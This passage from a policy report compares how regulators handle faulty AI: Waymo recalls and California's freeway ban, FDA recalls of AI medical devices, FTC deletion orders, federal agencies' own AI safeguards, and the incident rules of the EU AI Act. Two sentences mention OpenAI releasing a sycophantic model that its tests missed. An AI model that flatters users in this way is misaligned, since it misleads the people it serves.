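The June repair did not solve the problem. Later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three more followed on 9 November, when cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

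California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A spokesman said the driverless operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and cited earlier restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Companies need DMV permits to test driverless cars or run them commercially in the state, and the DMV can restrict or suspend a permit without first proving that a vehicle has a defect.

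The order became public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. By then, Waymo had paused freeway driving nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Its cars could still drive on city streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed-lane incidents, in which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. That recall had no final remedy, so the cars had to stay off freeways temporarily. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already installed the fix.

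News reports disagreed on how many vehicles Waymo's November recalls cover. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Rivers and Hale, 2026) gives 4,488, based on the filings. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871, which is the number in the June construction-zone recall and was probably copied from it. The November recalls cover Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall covered only fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver.

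The school-bus numbers differ for similar reasons. NHTSA first estimated 2,000 cars in October 2025. Waymo counted 3,067 from its records two months later, and the 2,895 in the recall query may leave out cars retired since then.

The DMV had used its permit powers more severely three years earlier. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, alleging among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled 950 vehicles in November.

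NHTSA concluded that Cruise had left the dragging out of its crash reports, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December. The Cruise crash shows that pulling over, which an expert recommended for cars like those in Wuhan, can also be dangerous if the car has misidentified what it hit.

### Waymo and Wuhan compared

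The table sets four Waymo cases beside the failure of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan.

| Case | Time to containment | Breadth of the halt | Published cause | Test for return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, from 22 September 2025 | 56 days until every car had the update | None, as Waymo declined to pause near schools | Detailed, for the recalled fault | Waymo's own validation of the update |
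| Waymo, flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Same day | Higher-speed roads at times and places with flood risk | Cars might slow but not stop; no reason given | None published; final remedy pending at filing |
| Waymo, construction zones, 18 May 2026 | One day, though similar incidents began on 11 April | Freeway driving | Failure to recognise zones, or wrong priorities | None published; Waymo resumed from 25 June |
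| Waymo, closed lanes, October to November 2026 | Two days after the 9 November incidents, about six weeks after the first | California freeways by order, other US freeways by Waymo's choice | Cars may enter closed lanes and keep driving; final remedy pending | Waymo must show the DMV that its correction works |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | By the next day | Whole city for about four months; reported national freeze on new permits | "System failure", a preliminary finding | None published; service returned in August |

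China's response was broader, with nationwide checks and a reported permit freeze that brought other operators under review along with Baidu. NHTSA's school-bus investigation covered only Waymo's system, and the DMV restricted only Waymo, so neither measure would have revealed the same trouble with cones or stop arms in another company's software.

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The figure is the company's own, but if it is even roughly right, stopping a whole service also puts some passengers into more dangerous cars. A narrow halt avoids most of that risk, so Austin's request for a pause while children were boarding buses was reasonable. Waymo should have accepted it until it could show that the violations had stopped.

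The United States did much better at explaining failures. Anyone can read why a Waymo drove around a school bus, when the company knew about the problem and what it changed. Waymo gave a completion date for its remedy, so NHTSA could compare incidents before and after that date. The NTSB's inquiry also found a human error that Waymo's recall report had not covered. After the Wuhan incident, outsiders had no root cause or description of a repair to check.

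California sets the clearest conditions for returning to service. The freeway restriction stays until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that the company must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Meanwhile, Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

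The DMV will need a demanding test because the failures are rare for any one car. Waymo's fleet had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. If a tenth of the fleet returned to the freeways for a week with the fault unrepaired, and incidents occurred independently at the same rate, there would be roughly an 80% chance of seeing none. The evidence will have to come from months of supervised driving, or from staged closures in which the DMV, not Waymo, decides where to put the cones.

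## How do US agencies respond to faulty AI outside road vehicles?

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because the company needs a state permit to run them without drivers. Most AI systems in the United States need no permit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises AI systems that count as medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that sell or use AI in a deceptive or unfair way. Federal agencies are supposed to oversee the AI they use.

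### How a fault in a medical device becomes a recall

A device maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably do so if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. This covers some near misses, which NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not. Makers usually have 30 days to report, or five working days if the danger requires urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors and patients can report any problem voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

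As with cars, a software update can count as a recall. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger. A class I product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. With a class II product, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. A class III product is unlikely to harm anyone. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if the danger is serious enough.

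A recall by Philips shows that a fault can last two years before anyone acts on it. In the company's service for monitoring heart patients at home, software screens recordings for dangerous rhythms and passes the worrying ones to technicians, who alert the patient's doctor. Because of a configuration error, some high-risk events between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached the technicians. The FDA put the correction in class I, and Philips had received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths. The error was in how the software routed events, not in a trained model, but the doctor would also have received no alert if a model had failed to flag the same events.

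Device makers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers who want to retrain their software every few months. A law passed in December 2022 therefore lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their possible risks and the tests each new version must pass. The maker can then release any version that stays within the plan without another FDA review.

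Such a plan can speed up a repair if it covers that kind of change. It can also let a new fault through if the tests don't check for it, as happened when OpenAI released its sycophantic model.

### What the recall records show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (about 6%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events, and delayed or lost function accounted for another 44.

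Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). This route requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not require a prospective test on people. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

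The 43% is a share of recall events, not devices. A recall that covered three devices counted as three events, and one device could have many events, so a few products may account for many of the early events. Nearly 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year. A spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

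A later study suggests a weaker link between clinical testing and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. Hardware may explain much of this threefold difference, because products that combined software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone.

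After adjusting for hardware and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues found that devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), though the data are also compatible with no difference. The 2025 study did not adjust for hardware. Both studies used the FDA's list of AI devices over nearly the same period, so the later one is not a fully independent check.

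Clinical testing is still worth requiring, because a maker that never tries its product in a clinic has less chance of finding a fault before it affects patients. But whether a study exists is a crude measure of how well a device was tested. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 13 of the same 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those 13 had details of the study's design.

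The records contain less information about whether the repairs worked. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall might still be open because faulty copies are in use, or only because nobody has closed the file. The study also left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so its count excludes faults fixed that way.

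### Errors that nobody reports

Adverse-event reports work best when something visibly goes wrong, such as a pump stopping, but an algorithm's error can be much harder to see. Suppose that software checks 10,000 scans for cancer, and 50 of them contain a tumour. Before an update, it finds 90% of the tumours and misses five. After the update, it finds 80% and misses ten. If the scans are spread across 20 hospitals, most hospitals will have no extra misses.

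If the software misses a tumour but the radiologist finds it, there is no injury to report. If the radiologist also misses it, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and the doctors may reasonably assume that the tumour was too small to see on the earlier scan. Someone would have to compare the software's results with patients' later diagnoses across many hospitals to notice that the software had become worse.

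Even a doctor who suspects the software may not be able to file a useful report. The FDA's form has fields for details such as model, lot and serial numbers, which suit a physical product. Two hospitals with the same model can run different software versions or set different alarm thresholds. If the report doesn't include the version, investigators cannot tell whether the problem began with an update.

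Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, only 14 had a matching report in the FDA's database. Another seven appeared only in safety notices that makers had issued in Europe, and 22 appeared in neither source. Some matches were probably missed because the search relied on the names of makers and products. The lack of a report can also be a good sign, since a company that finds a fault in its own tests can recall the product before anyone gets hurt. But an agency that waited for adverse-event reports would probably have missed many of these faults.

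Vague reports are also a problem. Reports on 18 of the 903 devices carried a code for insufficient information, and makers had recalled nine of those 18. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may conceal serious malfunctions.

### Ordering a company to delete its model

The FTC does not keep a list of approved AI products or receive routine reports of AI failures. Its main power comes from a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh the injury. The FTC usually investigates, drafts a complaint and negotiates a settlement. The settlement can require a company to delete data, destroy a model or stop using a technology. A company that later breaks the order risks civil penalties.

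In 2021, the FTC first required a company to delete facial recognition models. According to the FTC, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had used some of the pictures to develop its own facial recognition technology. The settlement required it to destroy the resulting models and algorithms as well as the photos, because deleting only the photos would have let it keep what it had gained from them.

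In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a similar case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, a commentary on an early deletion order, the lawyers Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues expected regulators not to "shy away from saying 'scrap it.'"

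In both cases the complaint was about how the company had obtained its data, not whether its models worked. Rite Aid's case in December 2023 was closer to a recall, because the FTC objected to what the system did. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and the models built from them.

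Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, about three years before the order. The order prevented the company from using it again, but came too late to contain the harm. A deletion order also cannot remove copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

### What the FTC has done since 2025

The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI products. Before this change, in 2024, it settled with Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. According to the complaint, the tool could write detailed product reviews from little input, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews.

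On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled that ban. Inside Privacy calls this the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to look for orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies mainly on the complaint's failure to allege that anyone published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew its customers were using it to deceive people. The commissioners argued that a tool with honest uses is not unlawful merely because somebody could misuse it.

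This principle is sound for general-purpose software, since almost any of it can help a fraudster. It is harder to decide how much evidence of misuse should be enough for the FTC to act. Thousands of reviews from one account are hard to explain as honest work, and the agency could have looked for where they ended up. The law covers practices that are only "likely" to cause injury, so the agency need not wait for a victim. The Rytr decision will probably make it harder to stop a risky AI service before anyone can document the harm.

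The FTC has continued to act against false claims about what AI can do. DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases since April 2025 over deceptive AI marketing. One was against Growth Cave, which had promised that its software would automate nearly all the work of setting up an online course, although users still had to do some of it by hand. A settlement with Air AI bans the company from marketing business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, most of which it will not have to pay because it lacks the money (MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026)). In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly misrepresenting an "Active Listening" marketing service.

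These cases can get customers refunds and stop the false advertising, but they don't require anyone to repair a model. Deletion has also become less common, at least in the privacy cases where it began. Law360 reported that a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive data handling requires no deletion or payment. The same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that "all options" were still available but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

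Correcting a model may even create a legal risk. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC warned that companies could be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). If the FTC adopts the proposal, companies could have to defend such changes to the federal government.

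### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's largest current inquiry concerns safety. In October 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a probe that began that summer (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to 50 pages. The agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies, which the FTC did not name, also received demands for testimony.

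A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that a company broke the law. It could still give the FTC a company's internal record of what went wrong and when its staff knew, which the agency normally lacks. Combining safety records with marketing material makes legal sense because a company that advertised safeguards it did not have may have deceived its customers. If the safeguards were weak but the company made no promises about them, the FTC would probably have to prove unfairness, which is harder.

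Anthropic told investors that the investigation could be costly and force significant changes to how it designs its models. Such changes would amount to a corrective action imposed without a recall law. The company had also warned that it would probably face more government scrutiny than its rivals, and Curi thought the demands appeared to confirm this. When no fixed event triggers an inquiry, the agency can choose its targets. NHTSA has less discretion under its reporting order, which sets the same thresholds for every company it names.

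### The duty to switch off the government's own AI

The strictest US rule on stopping the use of AI applies to the federal government itself. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo issued by the White House budget office (OMB) on 3 April 2025, gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for their high-impact uses, those that serve as a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. An agency "must safely discontinue" any such use that does not comply.

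Agencies must test the system before they deploy it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. After launch, agencies must monitor the system's performance, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. People affected by its decisions must be able to appeal where appropriate, and users and the public must be able to give feedback.

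A small, temporary pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. That officer can also waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The rules do not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards. The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a faulty system cannot use the memo to make an agency switch the system off.

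### What agencies did at the deadline

The deadline for federal agencies to meet AI risk management requirements passed on 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had "paused or discontinued" any use that did not meet the requirements, but did not name one. NASA said it had removed noncompliant uses. But according to its own inventory, its one remaining high-impact use was not yet fully compliant either, because its independent review was incomplete and its monitoring was still in development.

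The deadline improved some records. The Department of Veterans Affairs had left many questions about its high-impact systems blank in 2025. It then filled in the compliance fields for all 90 that it had deployed, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. But several departments, including Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security, had not published an update.

Other agencies reclassified uses they had labeled high-impact, as some had done in earlier inventories. The Department of Energy decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot were not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be sensible, since an office assistant seldom determines anyone's rights. The Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses, but in September its inspector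 general said that the agency needed better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Almost no agency reported a waiver. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review of a document search tool. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Agencies have little reason to request a waiver if they can reclassify a system or call it a pilot.

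Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found four newly retired systems. One was the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to estimate, on a scale of one to five, how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to flee. ICE also retired a high-impact résumé-screening tool that it had deployed only in January.

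The inventory does not give non-compliance as the reason for any of these shutdowns. ICE may have found the score inaccurate, replaced it, or dropped it to avoid the paperwork. FedScoop's reporting does not name any system that an agency switched off for failing the safeguards. The rule may have led agencies to retire weak systems quietly, or it may have had little to do with the retirements.

Other changes left less information. ICE relabelled a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its answers about safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and also deleted its answers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the agency had "deleted the evidence" of work it had already done.

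Later guidance may shrink the high-impact category further. In August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside that category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)), so an agency could now deploy something like ICE's résumé tool without the safeguards.

### Who notices, who can act and what the public learns

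| | Medical devices | Consumer protection | Government's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the fault | Makers, hospitals, doctors and patients | Customers, journalists, FTC staff | Mainly the agency using the system |
| Who can stop the system | The maker, or the FDA by order | The company, or the FTC through a settlement, an order or a court | The agency itself |
| What the public learns | The recall's class, reason and status, and many adverse-event reports | The complaint and final order, but little during an investigation | Changes in the inventory, often without a reason |

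The FDA's arrangement is the strongest of these. It combines a duty to report with the power to order a recall, and the public can look up the result. Its main weakness is that the people who are supposed to report an error may never see it.

The government's rule for the AI systems it uses itself is almost the opposite. An agency that runs a system has the logs, knows the version and can turn it off the same day. But the officials responsible for stopping the system are often the ones who wanted it, and they also decide whether the rule applies. The FTC is more independent and can compel a company to hand over its records, but its orders can come late, as in the Rite Aid case.

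### Systems that belong to no sector

The usual defence of leaving AI failures to sector agencies is that judging a failure takes knowledge of the field. A tool that flags too many healthy scans may be acceptable if a radiologist checks each one, but dangerous if its results lead straight to surgery. An FDA reviewer can tell these cases apart, while a general AI regulator would have to hire someone who could. Sector agencies also already work with the hospitals or carmakers that would have to carry out a repair.

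Critics reply that many AI systems fall outside every sector. One example is the chatbot from the China case, which starts giving the wrong dose for a common medicine after an update. In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, so a general assistant may not qualify. If it doesn't, its maker would have no duty to report the error to the FDA, and the FDA could not recall it. The FTC could investigate if the company had misled users or injured them unfairly, but it has no recall procedure and no deadline for a repair. Apart from some state laws on the most capable models, the company would largely decide what to fix and whom to tell.

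Sector agencies could also miss a fault in a model that many products share. If one model drafts hospital notes, screens applicants for a private employer and answers letters for a federal agency, three bodies might each see a few odd errors. None of them is responsible for connecting those errors, and none could order the developer to correct the model for everyone.

The FDA's expertise is a good reason to keep it in charge of medical devices, but expertise cannot justify the gap around general systems, which often have no sector expert to defer to. A recall power is hard to apply to general systems because it needs a standard for what counts as defective. The FDA can measure a device against its intended use, but the maker of a general chatbot can truthfully say that it never intended the chatbot to calculate doses, even if thousands of people use it that way.

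## What does the EU AI Act require after a serious incident?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it, or sells it under its own name) to report serious harm to the authorities and correct the cause. The same duty under the Act applies in many sectors, covering hiring tools, credit scores and policing software. The duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers probably won't have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest.

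### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days before most of it was due to apply. It postponed the three sections that define high-risk systems and set out most duties of the companies that make or use them. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The lawmakers' reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

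The postponement does not cover the part of the Act that contains Article 73, on incident reporting, and Article 72, on post-market monitoring (the provider's checks on a system in use), so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Sharing of information on serious incidents* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But both articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the test for "high-risk" is in the postponed sections. Until that test applies, no system counts as high-risk, so duties for such systems elsewhere in the Act "do not yet have practical effect", according to the Commission's slides for national delegations (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025).

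The slides concerned the proposal, but the final text kept the same structure. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the later dates for incident reporting. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as in force since August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. One argument for this reading is that the original Act postponed the classification of those products together with "the corresponding obligations", and the new wording drops that phrase. The Commission's reading is still stronger, because a company can hardly have a duty as the provider of a high-risk system before any system is classified as high-risk.

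Authorities can already use the Act's procedure for dangerous systems when a system breaks a rule now in force, because the procedure covers any AI system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Since 2 December 2026, those rules have included a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of older generative systems had to comply with the Act's transparency rules for synthetic content by the same day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

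The exemption for older systems whose design has not changed significantly depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so a company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged product without any duty to report incidents. This gives the provider of an older system an incentive to patch a serious fault lightly rather than redesign the system thoroughly, because a light patch may leave it outside the rules, while a redesign could bring it under all of them.

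### Who reports what, and when

An event can be a serious incident even if the AI system led to the harm only "indirectly". This matters because many AI systems only advise people. If a scanner misses a tumour, for example, the patient is harmed because a doctor relied on the result.

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each country where the incident occurred. It must do so immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider (or in some cases the company using the system) becomes aware of the incident:

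- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died, with an immediate report as soon as the provider suspects a link
- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of people's rights under EU law that affects several countries

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

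If a company that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. Anyone else who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the authorities.

The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report and notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. Those bodies can obtain documents through the authority and ask it to arrange a technical test of the system.

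Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report, and the Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information. Europeans may therefore learn much less about a faulty hiring tool than Americans can learn about a faulty robotaxi from NHTSA's website.

Some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead. It supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists exceptions to the first group, including AI in regulated products and systems that banks provide. The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. That may not be the country where people were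 harmed, and the Act should have required the Office to inform the authorities in both.

### Keeping the evidence

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Under this restriction, the provider only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission. Read literally, the rule limits investigations but not emergency repairs. It is also easy to follow with software, because a provider can save the faulty version and its logs, then switch users to an older version the same night. OpenAI could have done this when it withdrew its sycophantic model.

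Authorities get full access to the system's documentation and its training and testing data. They can see the source code only if other methods have failed and they need it to judge whether the system complies. If an investigation stalls because another company will not share information about the general-purpose model inside the system, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant.

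### From a repair to a ban across the Union

Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell distributors and deployers. This duty applies even without an order or an incident. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Providers could therefore have to report some near misses, which Article 73 doesn't cover because it requires actual harm. Article 20 is in the postponed part of the Act. The Commission can also limit how Article 20 applies to AI in regulated products if the law on those products protects people equally well.

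When an authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, or sooner if the law on that type of product sets a shorter limit. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the Union, not only those in the authority's own country.

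If the company does not do enough, the authority must prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must restrict the system too. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaches EU law, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the original notification to decide. If it upholds the measure, all member states must restrict the system. Otherwise, the first country must lift its measure. For banned practices, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

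Treating silence as agreement is sensible because it lets one competent authority protect people in countries whose own authorities are slow. Article 82 also lets an authority order changes to a high-risk system that breaks no rule but is still dangerous.

### An invented case in three countries

In this invented case, a Dutch software company starts selling a credit-scoring system to lenders in Belgium, Poland and Spain in early 2028. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, reminded its members in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The company built its own narrow model, so national authorities supervise the system. Later that year, an update begins to give unfairly low scores to applicants from one ethnic group. Day 0 is the day the company first hears of the problem.

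| Day | What happens | Deadline that follows |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | The faulty update goes live | None, because nobody has noticed |
| 0 | A Spanish lender examines its complaints and warns the provider | Day 15 for a report, if the warning makes the provider "aware" |
| 4 | The provider finds the same pattern in Belgium and Poland | Day 6, if this is a widespread infringement |
| 6 | The provider sends an incomplete report to all three countries | Day 13 for the authorities' "appropriate measures" |
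| 60 | Spain's authority finishes its evaluation and orders a correction | At most 15 working days, so about day 81 |
| 85 | The provider still disputes the finding, and Spain bans the system and notifies the others | Three months for objections |
| About 176 | Nobody has objected | Other countries must restrict the system without undue delay |
| About 268 | If there was an objection, the Commission must have decided by now | All countries restrict the system, or Spain lifts its ban |

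A cooperative provider could end the harm on day 4 by restoring the previous version. The later rows show what happens if the provider refuses, in which case Belgium and Poland can still act without waiting for Spain.

Delays can arise at several points. The Act sets no deadline for noticing the fault, so the 40 days before the warning could easily have been 200. The provider's lawyers may then argue that the low scores reflect income, not ethnic origin. If they are right, there may be no infringement and nothing to report, but a mistaken argument could make the provider miss the two-day deadline.

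The Act also sets no fixed time limit for the authority's evaluation. The 47 days between day 13 and day 60 are a guess, and a difficult case could take longer. "Appropriate measures" on day 13 could mean a suspension or just a letter asking for more data.

Correcting the score also doesn't help applicants the lenders have already rejected because of it. Neither Article 73 nor Article 79 requires the lenders to reconsider those applications, so the applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

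### Where another law already requires a report

The Act narrows the reporting duty when a provider already has to report under other EU rules. Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. The same limit applies to listed uses if another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider. The discrimination in the invented credit case would still be reportable, because it breaches fundamental rights.

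This avoids two reports about one injury, but someone has to decide which law covers each incident. If a diagnostic tool misses skin cancers more often in patients with dark skin, the missed cancers belong under device law, while the unequal treatment may count as a breach of rights under the AI Act. The two reports could go to different offices, and each might see only part of the problem.

Article 73 does not apply to some products, including cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves almost entirely to their own sectors' laws. A European crash like Zoox's in Las Vegas would therefore not go through this procedure. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, but the Commission must add requirements that reflect Articles 72 and 73 to the machinery rules. These should apply by 2 August 2028.

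### Guidance that is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the draft's purposes as early warning for authorities, accountability for providers, timely correction and public trust.

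The draft covers what counts as a serious incident, how to assess causation and when a provider becomes aware of an incident. According to the training company AI CERTs, one of its practical examples treats biased credit scoring that excludes groups of people as an incident involving fundamental rights. This example supports reporting in the invented case, although a draft example does not bind a court.

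Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. Latvijas Banka still describes the guidance as a draft on a page that reflects the July amendments. The postponement has made the final version less urgent, but companies need time to build reporting into their contracts and software.

The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply, to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The original Act required a binding template for these plans by February 2026, but the amendments replaced it with a voluntary one.

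### When does a provider know?

Companies complain that the definition of a serious incident is too vague to apply, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the confusion caused by the Act's many undefined or loosely described terms. For example, the definition covers incidents that "indirectly" lead to harm but sets no clear limit on how indirect the link can be. It is unclear whether it would cover a case where someone is refused a loan, loses their home and falls ill a year later.

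Broad wording is easier to defend in a reporting rule than in a rule about blame, because a report is not an admission of fault. The "reasonable likelihood" standard also lets authorities learn of a problem before anyone has proved its cause. That early notice is worth some unnecessary reports, as long as authorities can sort through them.

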